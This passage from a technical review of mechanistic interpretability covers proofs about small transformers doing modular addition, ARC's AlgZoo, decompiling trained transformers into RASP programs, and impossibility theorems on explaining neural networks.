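Here ε(l) is the largest possible error after layer l, e(l) is the error from the explanation of that layer, and K(l) is the most that the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If every layer adds an error of 0.01 and can triple the errors that reach it, the bound after ten layers is about 295. In a real network the errors would mostly point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, but a proof can use this only if someone can show why it happens.

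Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short reason why a network is accurate. If so, researchers could correctly identify the simple algorithm a network runs and still have no short proof of its accuracy. They suggest that future work could replace worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

### How an MLP layer multiplies waves

The networks that find the largest number have no MLP layer, and the MLP was the main gap in Nanda and colleagues' account of addition modulo 113. Zhong and colleagues' account of the Pizza algorithm had the same gap, since they confirmed what the MLP does by running it on every input, which amounts to a brute-force proof for that layer.

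Yip and colleagues filled much of this gap for transformers that add modulo 59 with constant attention and therefore use Pizza. Each of the 512 neurons responds mainly to one frequency. Its input is roughly proportional to

cos(w(a−b)/2)·cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ),

where φ is the neuron's phase (the shift of its wave). The output weights then multiply the ReLU's output by approximately cos(wc + 2φ) and add it to the logit for c.

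The phase in the output weights is therefore twice the phase in the input. Yip and colleagues plotted the two against each other for the neurons at frequency 12 and found an almost perfect straight line. The phases are also spread fairly evenly around the circle.

To see what this achieves, write s for w(a+b)/2 and leave out the factor that depends on a − b, which is the same for every neuron at that frequency. Each neuron then contributes

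ReLU(cos(s + φ))·cos(wc + 2φ)

multiplied by a weight of its own. This is the area of a rectangle whose height is the value of a curve at φ and whose width is the neuron's weight. Adding up many such rectangles is a standard way to approximate the area under a curve. The MLP layer therefore approximately computes the integral

∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ))·cos(wc + 2φ) dφ, for φ from −π to π.

It can be solved in three steps.

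1. Substitute θ = s + φ. The ReLU is zero unless θ lies between −π/2 and π/2, so only that range counts. With d = w(a+b−c), the integral becomes ∫ cos θ·cos(2θ − d) dθ.

2. Split the second cosine: cos(2θ − d) = cos 2θ·cos d + sin 2θ·sin d. The part with sin 2θ adds up to zero, because its values at θ and −θ cancel.

3. What remains is cos d multiplied by ∫ cos θ·cos 2θ dθ. Since cos θ·cos 2θ = ½(cos θ + cos 3θ), this integral is ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3.

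The result is (2/3)·cos(w(a+b−c)). Restoring the factor left out earlier gives Pizza's score, |cos(w(a−b)/2)|·cos(w(a+b−c)), apart from the constant 2/3.

The derivation also explains why the phases double. Doubling turns the midpoint's half angle into the full angle of the sum, and it removes the effect of the sign of cos(w(a−b)/2). A negative value is equivalent to shifting every neuron's phase by half a turn, which becomes a full turn after doubling. The multiplication and the absolute value both come from adding up many neurons with different phases, and no single neuron performs either operation.

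Yip and colleagues then used the integral to bound the MLP's error without running it on every input. The height of the curve can't change by more than 2 for each unit of angle, so a rectangle's width and position bound its error for any a, b and c. Adding up these bounds takes time proportional to the number of neurons. The whole calculation is linear in the number of parameters, which is about as fast as possible, since any proof requires reading the weights at least once.

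| Key frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual error | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Proven limit on the error | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

The percentages are relative to the average size of the integral. A limit below 100% is informative, because guessing zero without knowing anything about the layer would give an error of 100%. But the proven limits are at least ten times the actual errors. Yip and colleagues say they don't fully understand how the network spaces its rectangles, which overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, so they can't show how far the resulting errors cancel.

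The limits in the table also cover only part of what the MLP does. A ReLU is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2, and the table covers only the |x|/2 term. For the whole ReLU, the best limit at frequency 12 is 0.55, larger than the integral's average size of 0.42. The analysis also leaves out some smaller contributions to the logits, so it doesn't yet prove that any of these networks adds correctly.

The explanation seems to apply widely. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency. In those 100, the integral was accurate to within 10% for 82% of the key frequencies. But all 151 networks had constant attention. The neurons at some frequencies in the modulo-113 network may well work the same way, though Yip and colleagues didn't test this.

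### How large a network such proofs can cover

Researchers have obtained useful guarantees about whole networks only for tiny ones, such as Gross and colleagues' one-layer transformers and Wu and colleagues' networks with one hidden layer. One obstacle is that researchers had to write each proof by hand for a particular network and task.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* offers a way to automate this. The method starts from a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the activations in many layers of a model with one shared list of features. A general procedure turns any crosscoder into a proof about its model. The researchers applied it to a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The bound for the full model was vacuous, as they expected, but they got useful bounds for individual MLP layers.

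Much of the error in the MLP layers comes from features that act on the same neuron. The proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered, but that feature accounted for just 30% of the total on average. Penalising such overlaps when training the crosscoder raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder still reproduced the activations almost as well. However, replacing the activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions preserved more than 90% of an MLP layer's contribution in the first layer but only 13% in the last.

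For larger models such as GPT-2, Ladner and Althoff (*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026) verify only how closely an interpretable stand-in matches a single layer on inputs near a given sentence.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' work, now looks for estimates instead of worst-case proofs. In January 2026 it released *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC treats an explanation as a way to estimate a network's accuracy from its weights, without testing it on examples. It counts the bits of surprise the explanation leaves, including every coincidence in the weights that an investigator had to check. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total does not exceed the bits of optimisation that went into selecting its weights.

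One of these networks has 10 parameters and identifies the smaller of two numbers. ARC estimated its error rate at 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation required checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights (14 bits), four comparisons (4 bits) and two near-equalities (22 bits). These total 40 bits, which is plausibly the number of bits that training supplied, so ARC considers this network fully understood.

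The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Its researchers have also worked extensively on a 432-parameter network that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers. They identified neurons that keep track of the largest number so far, and others that do the same but leave one number out. They extended this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in their own version, or estimate its accuracy as efficiently as random testing does. Both networks are recurrent (they read a sequence one number at a time) rather than transformers, though ARC's collection also includes small transformers.

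### What "fully reverse-engineered" can mean

A formula can explain nearly all the variance in a network's outputs and still describe the wrong algorithm, so a close fit does not show that the network is fully reverse-engineered. In Yip and colleagues' networks, attention is constant and the MLP layers carry out Pizza, yet the Pizza formula explained 86% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula explained 98%. A researcher who compared only the fits would have chosen Clock. The outputs look more like Clock's because each neuron also carries a weaker wave at twice its main frequency. This wave helps the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, which is where Pizza is weak.

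Another possible standard is that the proposed algorithm gives the right answer on every input. This is easy to check for a small task, but it doesn't show which algorithm the network uses, since Clock and Pizza both add correctly. An algorithm that is always right also can't account for the network's mistakes. The transformers that find the largest of four numbers get about 13,000 inputs wrong on average. "Attend to the largest number and copy it" describes well how they work, but following it would never produce those errors.

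A short proof is a stricter test, because the explanation has to both simplify the network and bound how far the real weights depart from it. A strong guarantee is therefore strong evidence for the explanation. A weak one is harder to interpret, since the explanation might be wrong, the proof might be clumsy, or there might be no short reason why the leftover errors are harmless. Guarantees also vary in strength, so there is no obvious point at which a network counts as "fully" reverse-engineered.

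The compiled frac_prevs network from Tracr meets all three standards. Its weights follow from the program, apart from a negligible amount of attention to the wrong positions. Trained transformers do less well. For addition modulo 113, Nanda and colleagues' formula explains 95% of the variance and gives the right answers, but neither they nor Yip and colleagues derived a short proof that the network adds correctly. Gross and colleagues did prove that trained transformers achieve high accuracy, but their 95.3% guarantee relies on 12,800 unexplained values that the program looks up. When they used more of their explanation, the guarantee fell to about 70%.

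## Programs extracted automatically from trained transformers

Tracr compiles programs into transformer weights, and Nanda and colleagues found by hand that training can put an algorithm there too. Readable networks could still be rare, and analysing each one by hand takes too long to check many. Researchers can apply an automatic method to dozens of ordinarily trained networks without having to guess the algorithm first.

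### Earlier decompilers

Early decompilers worked only on Tracr's own output. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them with Tracr and trained another transformer to translate the weights back into code. On 1,000 new programs, 73% of the translations computed the same function as the original. But they point out that trained weights look very different from Tracr's, and their decompiler had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it translated.

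Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, modified the transformer so that every trained network can be converted into code. Each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream. Each attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, and either copies from a single position or counts matches. Each MLP is a lookup table. Gradient descent can't train all-or-nothing choices directly, so training starts with mixtures of the options and gradually narrows each mixture to one option. A fixed procedure then converts the network into a Python program that behaves identically.

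These Transformer Programs reached more than 99% accuracy on five of seven small tasks taken from Weiss and colleagues, but they did much worse than ordinary transformers on longer inputs. Friedman and colleagues also concede that the programs can be "complicated and non-intuitive". A network that sorts short sequences became about 300 lines of Python with many rules of thumb. For example, one head attends to a 1 when filling the first places in the sorted list and to a 4 when filling later ones.

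*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) examines two larger programs, each more than 2,000 lines long, that list the values in a sequence from most to least frequent. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one program returned 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the mistake to a step that correctly counted four 4s. The program then used this count to lower the score of 3 by 8.6 but the score of 4 by only 1.4, so 4 scored highest again. This explains the output causally, but they did not recover the program's full algorithm.

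### Rewriting an ordinary transformer as a program

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for transformers with the GPT-2 architecture that were trained in the usual way. The method rewrites the whole network as a program, then removes whatever the network doesn't need.

The programs are written in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a dialect with the same basic operations as RASP. In D-RASP, `select` gives each pair of positions a numerical score instead of a yes or no, and `aggregate` applies softmax to the scores. A program can therefore spread attention unevenly, as trained heads do. Another operation, `project`, turns a variable into logits.

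The dimensions of a trained network's residual stream have no labels, but its inputs do. Before the first layer, the vector at each position is E·token + P·pos, where token and pos are one-hot vectors and E and P are the embedding matrices. As in Tracr, an attention head scores two positions with a single matrix, here called M:

(E·token + P·pos)ᵀ · M · (E·token + P·pos)

Multiplying this out gives four terms, which pair token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. In the token–token term, the matrices combine into EᵀME, a table with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. A reader can use it to look up how strongly a "b" attends to an "a" without knowing anything about the residual stream. Each of the four terms becomes a `select` line. The same kind of multiplication works for later layers and for the logits. It doesn't work for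 MLPs because they are nonlinear, so each MLP becomes an elementwise operation that contains the original MLP.

Layer normalization is an obstacle because it divides each position's vector by a number that depends on the whole vector, so the terms no longer separate. Huang and colleagues assume that replacing this number with a constant changes the outputs negligibly. They prove that if the replacement is exact, the D-RASP program computes the same outputs as the network, and its variables are enough to reconstruct the residual stream at every layer. In practice, they fit the constants and check how much the outputs change.

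The resulting program can be enormous. In a network with four heads per layer, the heads turn each variable into five, the original and one new version per head. Giving each of these its own MLP operation doubles the number, so the number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head also needs a `select` line for every pair of variables, which comes to 16 million lines in the fourth layer alone. For the task of finding the most frequent letter in a string, a one-layer network became a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network became one of 16,201,616 lines. The longer program describes real causes, as a complete trace of the network would, but it is too long for anyone to read.

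### Reducing the program to a few lines

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues attach a switch to each connection in the network. They train the switches to turn off as many connections as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to the original ones. Switching a connection off replaces what it carries with a constant, so it no longer transmits anything about the input. Training also picks the constant that does the least harm, so a connection can be removed if any constant is good enough to replace it. Gross and colleagues' pessimal ablation instead assumes the most harmful values. Huang and colleagues prune whole heads and MLPs before finer parts, so they never have to write out all 16 million lines.

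The method then simplifies what remains. It tries to replace each matrix with one from a short library, such as "attend to the same token" or "attend to the previous position", and each MLP with a simple function, such as one that picks out the largest value. If nothing in the library fits a matrix, further training pushes its entries towards zero and whole numbers, and a person has to interpret the result. The library covered only 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the MLPs in the final programs, so people still did much of the interpreting.

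Both programs for finding the most frequent letter shrank to the same three lines. The first line averages the tokens, which gives each letter's share of the string. The second uses these shares as logits, and the third applies softmax. The most frequent letter has the largest share, so it gets the highest probability.

### Which networks the method could decompile

Huang and colleagues trained transformers with one to four layers on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. The training inputs had up to 50 tokens and the test inputs up to 150. Zhou and colleagues had conjectured in 2024 that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also succeed on longer ones. If transformers generalize this way because they learn such a program, it should be possible to extract one from those that do.

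For each task, the table includes only the network that generalized best to longer inputs. A decompilation counts as successful if the program agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs.

| Kind of task | Generalized to longer inputs | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | no | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | no | 3 | 0 |

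The eight successes on algorithmic tasks included sorting, counting upwards and copying strings with no repeated tokens. The three failures were binary addition, copying strings with many repeated tokens, and deciding whether the number of 1s in a string is even.

To see how much the results depended on chance, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different random starting weights on each of the eight tasks. All ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter yielded the same program. But generalization did not perfectly predict whether a network could be decompiled. On one copying task, all ten networks generalized but only seven could be decompiled. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, the method decompiled two networks although none of the ten generalized.

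The decompiled programs also show that a network can change its algorithm during training while its answers stay nearly the same. In the copying task where seven of the ten networks could be decompiled, no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice, so a network can find its place by matching the last two symbols. At one point in training, one network did this with two comparisons, one for each symbol, and added their scores. By the end, its MLP combined three neighbouring symbols into a single variable, and attention compared the values of that variable instead.

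### A program that matches brackets

One of the formal languages consists of correctly nested brackets, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one, and never more than four open at once. After each symbol, the network has to give every symbol that may come next, including the end of the string. Huang and colleagues extracted this program from a one-layer network with two attention heads:

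```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line has no selector, so it attends equally to every position so far. The result is the share of "a", the share of "b" and the share of the beginning-of-string token. The second line turns these shares into a score for each possible next symbol, following three rules:

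- "a" may come next if the share of "a" minus the share of "b" is less than four times the share of the beginning token.
- "b" may come next if the share of "a" is larger than the share of "b".
- The string may end if the two shares are equal.

The beginning token occurs exactly once, so its share is 1/n in a sequence of n tokens. Comparing the other shares with it is the same as comparing counts, so the first rule checks that fewer than four brackets are open. The third line passes the scores on unchanged, and the fourth converts each score into a probability separately, because several symbols may be allowed at once.

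| String so far | Share of beginning token | Share of "a" | Share of "b" | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0 | 0 | a, end |
| aab | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | a, b |
| aaaa | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | b |
| aabb | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | a, end |

After "aaaa", the difference between the shares is 4/5, which equals four times 1/5, so a fifth opening bracket is not allowed.

The program agreed with the network on 99% of test strings. It also predicts the results of interventions. If an experimenter runs the network on "aab" but replaces the averages with those for "aaaa", the network should stop allowing "a" and still allow "b".

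The second line is still the network's own MLP because nothing in the library matched it. Huang and colleagues worked out the three rules by checking which symbols the MLP allowed for sample inputs. This was practical because the MLP's input had become a few labelled shares instead of 256 unlabelled numbers.

The networks for depths 2 and 12 use similar algorithms, but their programs are longer. Some of their heads give "a" and "b" unequal weight, so other steps have to correct the resulting counts.

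### What 90% agreement shows

The 90% threshold is stricter for tasks with longer outputs, because the program and the network must agree on every token of an output. If the task is to copy 100 tokens and disagreements are independent, 90% agreement on whole outputs requires about 99.9% agreement on each token. Finding the most frequent letter takes only one output token, so the threshold requires 90% agreement on that token.

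Even so, the threshold allows a program to disagree with the transformer on one input in ten, and such a program is not a complete explanation by Rudin's standard. Huang and colleagues also apply the threshold before the final simplification, after which agreement fell to 80% for one of the programs they present and 86% for another. Most programs did better, and average agreement after simplification was 95%.

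Agreement on random samples can also miss rare failures. Lee and colleagues tested a Transformer Program that counts how often each value occurs in a sequence. It got every sampled test right, but on seven copies of the number 4 it answered six. The program had counted to seven correctly, but "seven" was not among its possible answers because its training data contained no example with seven copies. When they ran another network of the same design on all 335,922 possible inputs, it got 42 wrong. These tests compared outputs with the correct answers, but comparing a program with a network has the same weakness if it uses only random samples.

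An extracted program may give the same answers as its network but reach them differently. The evidence that the two work the same way is better than for ProPublica's model of COMPAS, which was fitted only to outputs. Huang and colleagues start by rewriting the weights exactly, so each line that survives corresponds to a real path through the network. But some later steps involve new training. The method fits new MLPs when it splits an old one into parts, and it adjusts the remaining matrices partly by how well the program does the task. Lindner and colleagues' compressed sorting network came to differ from its program during this kind of training, and an extracted program could also come to differ from its network. Testing only the outputs might not reveal this.

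A program can also be short because one line covers most of the computation without giving its details. The program extracted for one of the formal languages, strings with an even number of "a"s, has five lines. The first two find where the string starts, and the third passes this and the current position to an MLP, which does nearly the whole task by determining whether the number of "a"s so far is even. The program shows which information the MLP uses and what it computes, but not how. Nanda and colleagues' account of addition modulo 113 had the same gap.

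### Why some networks could not be decompiled

Huang and colleagues argue that networks which fail on longer inputs probably rely on heuristics and contain no short program to extract. They see this as a finding about transformers, not a failure of the method. Some of their results support this view. When they left the original layer normalization in place, most of the networks they couldn't decompile still needed a large share of their connections. Networks of similar size trained on the same task could differ in whether they were decompilable, so size doesn't explain the difference. The method also failed on a copying network that was 99.9% accurate on inputs of up to 50 tokens but only 81% accurate on the longest ones. After more training, the network reached 99% on the longest inputs and the method succeeded.

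But part of the pattern comes from the test. A program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, and if the network doesn't generalize, its mistakes on long inputs may follow no simple rule. Huang and colleagues took six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but much worse on the longest inputs, and repeated the analysis on short inputs only. Three of the six could then be decompiled. For the other three, replacing layer normalization with constants still eliminated almost all agreement with the original networks, even on inputs those networks handled perfectly.

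The method also failed on five formal languages where the networks were 100% accurate at every length tested, because constants could not replace layer normalization. These failures are harder to explain by the lack of a program to extract. One of the five tasks is matching brackets to depth three, and a short program for it exists, since changing the 4 to a 3 in the rules for depth four gives one. The network may have learned something else, or it may use the division in layer normalization as a step in its calculation, which D-RASP with constant factors cannot express. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a short program for this reason, although they think this is uncommon.

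It is more plausible that no program exists for another of the five languages, in which the last symbol other than 2 must be a 0. Earlier theoretical work suggests that C-RASP, a dialect based on counting, cannot express this rule. Huang and colleagues prove that D-RASP programs that don't use positions can compute exactly the same functions as C-RASP if the D-RASP programs' numbers are rounded and their matrix entries meet a technical condition.

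A failed decompilation is therefore fairly weak evidence that a network is unreadable, because it shows only that one method, with one language and one assumption about layer normalization, did not find a short program. Multiplication modulo 113 also looked hard to interpret until someone put the numbers in the right order.

### Sub-programs in language models

Huang and colleagues have not applied their method to language models. They think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a simple RASP program, because its training text is so varied and includes grammar and knowledge of the world. But they suggest that a language model might contain readable sub-programs for particular tasks.

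The main example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. The method extracted this mechanism from the network that copies strings without repeated tokens. One attention head labels each position with the token before it, and a second finds the position whose label matches the current token. Other researchers have found induction heads in real language models.

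In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) recovered the same two steps from a toy transformer with a different automatic method, which splits weight matrices into simple pieces. They also applied the method to the smallest version of GPT-2, using one sentence about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and another about Tiger Woods playing golf. Suppressing one or two pieces made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete, with little effect on the other. This shows where the model draws on a particular fact, but the result is far from a program for even one task.

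## Impossibility theorems checked against the explained networks

If one method fails to explain a network, another may still succeed, unless a theorem proves that no explanation exists. Several recent papers contain results that seem to prove this, but the explained networks either don't meet the theorems' premises or fall outside their conclusions.

### A limit from Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line loop prints them. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. The conditional version, C(y|x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given x as input.

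In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang use this quantity to relate how well a system performs to how long its explanation must be. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the system gives output y on input x, and let e be an explanation of what it does on that input. With E for the average over the inputs and correct outputs that the system meets in use, they prove that

E[−log Q(y|x)] + E[length of e] ≥ E[C(y|x)] − small terms

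The first term is the expected log perplexity, which is near zero if the system gives the correct outputs high probability. The small terms are a constant that is the same for every system and a logarithm of the explanation's length. The explanation must also be completely faithful, meaning that a fixed program can use it to calculate the system's output probabilities to any precision.

The proof uses the explanation e to compress outputs. The probabilities can be calculated from e, and a standard code then represents an output of probability Q in about −log Q bits. For example, an output with probability 1/8 takes about three bits. The explanation and the encoded output together make a program that produces y from x, and no such program can be shorter than C(y|x). If the outputs are complex and the system predicts them well, most of the program's length must come from the explanation.

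Addition modulo 113 is not complex in this sense. A one-line program computes the answer from a and b, and the answer fits into seven bits. The right-hand side of the inequality is so small that an explanation of almost any length satisfies it. The same is true of frac_prevs and the other small tasks that researchers have explained. Suzuki and Wang accept such cases, noting that a perfect system with a perfect explanation is easy to find if the task is just to repeat the input.

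The three lines of frac_prevs are a completely faithful explanation even by this strict definition. A fixed program could compile them with Tracr, run the resulting network and reproduce every output exactly. Nanda and colleagues' formula for addition does not qualify, because it leaves 5% of the variance in the logits unexplained and so gives slightly different probabilities. But the theorem doesn't rule out a better formula that is just as short.

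Suzuki and Wang also note that the same inequality applies to explanations of a network's internal values if those values are counted as part of its output. This version matters more for the modulo-113 network. The exact activations of its 512 neurons contain many digits that no known formula predicts, so a short account of the neurons' behavior will probably not reproduce every digit.

### What the limit means for open-ended text

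Nobody can work out a stranger's date of birth from their name. A language model that correctly gives people's dates of birth must have stored them, so a complete explanation of the model has to include their complexity. The theorem is therefore relevant to open-ended text. Still, as Suzuki and Wang acknowledge, it is only a hypothesis that real text is complex, because nobody can calculate its complexity. Their evidence is that programs wrote poor text before large language models. The many arbitrary facts in ordinary text seem a better reason to believe the hypothesis.

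Even for text, the theorem sets a low minimum on the length of an explanation. C(y|x) can't be much larger than the length of y, because a program can contain y. For a one-page answer, the inequality therefore never requires an explanation longer than about a page. Suzuki and Wang add that an explanation covering all inputs must be at least as long as the explanation for any single input, but this still leaves the minimum at about a page.

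The minimum length of a complete explanation is larger if a long list of questions counts as one input. Suppose a model is asked for the birth dates of a million people born over a century, and assigns each correct date a probability close to 1. Specifying one day in a century takes about 15 bits, so if the dates follow no pattern, a complete explanation of the model must contain about 15 million bits. At the reading speed that Suzuki and Wang assume, 238 words a minute, reading it would take about 33 hours without a break.

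### Is a short explanation an understandable one?

Suzuki and Wang assume that nobody can interpret an explanation too long to read, whatever it contains, but they don't define interpretability directly. One objection is that a long text can be regular, like the million repetitions of "01". They reply that a regular text has a short equivalent, so the theorem would rule it out too.

Their reply doesn't cover long texts that are irregular but easy to use. The list of a million birth dates is one example, since a reader could look up any name and see exactly why the model gave that date. Length is a more serious obstacle when the parts of an account depend on each other, so that nobody can check one part without remembering many others, but the theorem doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of text.

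Short explanations can also be useless. Someone could describe the modulo-113 network exactly by giving the training code and the random seed, which would probably fill a few pages. As long as the arithmetic is repeatable, this recipe reproduces every weight, so it is completely faithful in the theorem's sense. But it doesn't tell the reader that the network adds by rotating, which took research to discover. Reading the roughly 225,000 weights themselves, at 16 bits each, would take only about eight hours at the same speed, but the reader would learn almost nothing.

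Suzuki and Wang's proof requires only that shortness be necessary for understanding, so the recipe doesn't undermine it. The recipe does show that low Kolmogorov complexity doesn't guarantee understanding. Suzuki and Wang also note that their theorem ignores running time, and a short program can take far more steps than a person could follow. They add that the theorem covers only completely faithful explanations, so it sets no limit on ones that are very slightly inaccurate.

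### Explanations simpler than the model

The "Complexity Gap Theorem" that Cheng cites comes from Rao's *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025). Rao treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a function g that approximates f. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f on every input. The theorem is that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, then f and g give different outputs for at least one input.

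The proof is short. If f and g agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

K(f) depends on what a network computes, not on how many weights it has, so parameter count is the wrong measure of complexity for arguing that a network must be inexplicable. The modulo-113 network gives the right answer for every pair. A single mistake among the roughly 8,900 unseen pairs would have raised its average loss on them to at least 7 × 10^−5, about 300 times the actual figure. Its function is therefore addition modulo 113, and the rule "add the numbers and take the remainder" is exactly as complex as that function. Rao also proves that a simple function always has an equally simple explanation with no error.

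If we instead treat the network's 113 logits as its output, the function is much more complex, because it includes all the small irregularities that this network happened to learn. Nanda and colleagues' short formula can't reproduce them all, but it still gives the right answer the highest score every time. The theorem correctly covers both the formula's perfect explanation of the answers and its imperfect explanation of the logits.

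Under Rao's definition, "add the numbers and take the remainder" counts as a perfect explanation of the network's answers, although it leaves out how the network computes them. Clock and Pizza would count as the same explanation. The theorem is about stand-in models, such as the one ProPublica fitted to COMPAS, and it applies to mechanisms only if f includes the internal steps.

Gross and colleagues' networks, which find the largest of four numbers, each make about 13,000 mistakes on average. The function a network computes includes these mistakes, so it is much more complex than the rule "output the largest number." If the mistakes followed no pattern, listing the inputs where they occur would take about 150,000 bits. The rule leaves the mistakes out and still predicts the network's answer on more than 99.9% of inputs. Rao's theorem guarantees at least one difference between the rule and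 the network, but not that there are many differences or that they matter.

Rao also claims stronger results, and two of them are false as stated. The first is that any explanation even slightly shorter than a random table of yes-or-no answers must almost always get at least a quarter of the entries wrong. But a program could store three quarters of the table, guess the rest and get only about an eighth wrong. The second is a minimum error for explanations of smooth functions, which Rao takes as proof that explaining them becomes exponentially harder as the number of inputs grows. But a function that always outputs zero is smooth, and one line explains it perfectly however many inputs it has.

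Most tables of answers have no short exact description, because there are far more possible tables than short programs. If a transformer memorised random answers to all 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113, describing its answers would almost certainly take about 87,000 bits, which is the size of the table. Some transformers therefore have no short and complete explanation. This is due to the table they store, and would be true of any other machine that stored it.

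### Looking at one component at a time

Some results show the limits of particular methods. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied transformers that learn to match brackets of several types, as in "[()]". They call a method "myopic" if it examines one part of a network on its own, such as an attention pattern or a weight matrix.

Programmers usually match brackets with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing it when its partner arrives. The bracket on top is always the next one to close. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to do this by attending to the last bracket still open. Wen and colleagues asked whether a transformer that solves the task must have such a head.

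One theorem covers two-layer transformers in which the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth (the number of brackets open at that point). For such a transformer to be correct on strings of any length, its second attention layer must satisfy a balance condition, which requires the two brackets of each matched pair to cancel each other out.

Matched pairs don't change which closing bracket can come next. It is "]" after "[" and also after "[()()()". If each "()" affected the attention layer's output, enough pairs would obscure the "[", and the network could no longer identify which type was open.

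Many attention patterns satisfy this condition, including one that attends equally to every earlier position. Matched pairs of brackets cancel, leaving a sum over the brackets that are still open, labelled by depth. The MLP can then pick out the deepest one. Networks that Wen and colleagues trained with this uniform attention reached more than 99% accuracy.

Ordinary training also produces very different attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained each design from 40 random starting points and measured how much the patterns differed on a test string. For ordinary two-layer networks, the average difference was 2.20 with positional information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. Most of the patterns didn't look like a stack, although all the networks were at least 97% accurate.

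A single weight matrix can be just as uninformative. Wen and colleagues proved that a large enough transformer with random weights almost certainly contains a good approximation of any given smaller transformer, which someone could extract by setting some weights to zero. Two networks extracted from the same random transformer can compute different functions and still share any one weight matrix the investigator picks, so that matrix alone can't reveal which function a network computes.

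The explained networks are consistent with all of this. In two of them, a single component looks uninformative even though the whole network has a readable explanation. The second attention layer of frac_prevs attends equally to every position so far, so its pattern doesn't show that the program counts the letter "x". That information is in the MLP layer before it. Huang and colleagues' bracket-matching network also attends equally to every earlier position, but their program still explains it.

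Wen and colleagues write that their results do not contradict research that aims to understand whole circuits, such as the study of addition modulo 113. Their own theorem, a general account of how such networks must work, helped them improve networks, although the attention patterns alone had no practical value. When they added a training penalty that encourages matched pairs to cancel, the networks became more accurate on strings about 16 times longer than those they had trained on.

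### When any algorithm fits any network

A more serious problem for mechanistic explanations is that their tests may be too easy to pass. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) examines causal abstraction, the idea that an algorithm describes a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables match interventions on the network. The interchange interventions on the three-number adder are an example of such a test.

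In that adder the variable sat in one hidden unit, but a variable may also be spread across several. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that re-encodes all the activations in a layer. They swap part of the new encoding between two runs, map the result back and let the network continue. They usually allow only linear maps and train the map so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's.

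Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task describes any network that performs it. The theorem has five premises:

- There are only countably many possible inputs, which is true of text.
- Every input produces different activations in each layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In each layer, there are activations that would lead to any possible output.
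- The network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

The second premise allows a sufficiently complicated map to identify the original input from the activations. The map can then compute what the algorithm would output after a swap. The third premise guarantees that some set of activations will make the network give that output, so the network matches the algorithm perfectly, even though the map did the computation.

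They found such maps in experiments on language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. With a non-linear map, the algorithm matched the models perfectly under interventions, even when their weights were random and they couldn't do the task.

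Linear maps gave more sensible results. In the largest model, their success rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, and was close to perfect only at the end of training. The non-linear map also failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in its training data. Sutter and colleagues take this failure as a sign that explanations should be required to work on new inputs. But they say they cannot formally justify preferring linear maps, and some networks seem to store information non-linearly. Investigators therefore have to choose how complicated a map to allow, without an accepted principle for setting the limit.

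### Findings in random networks

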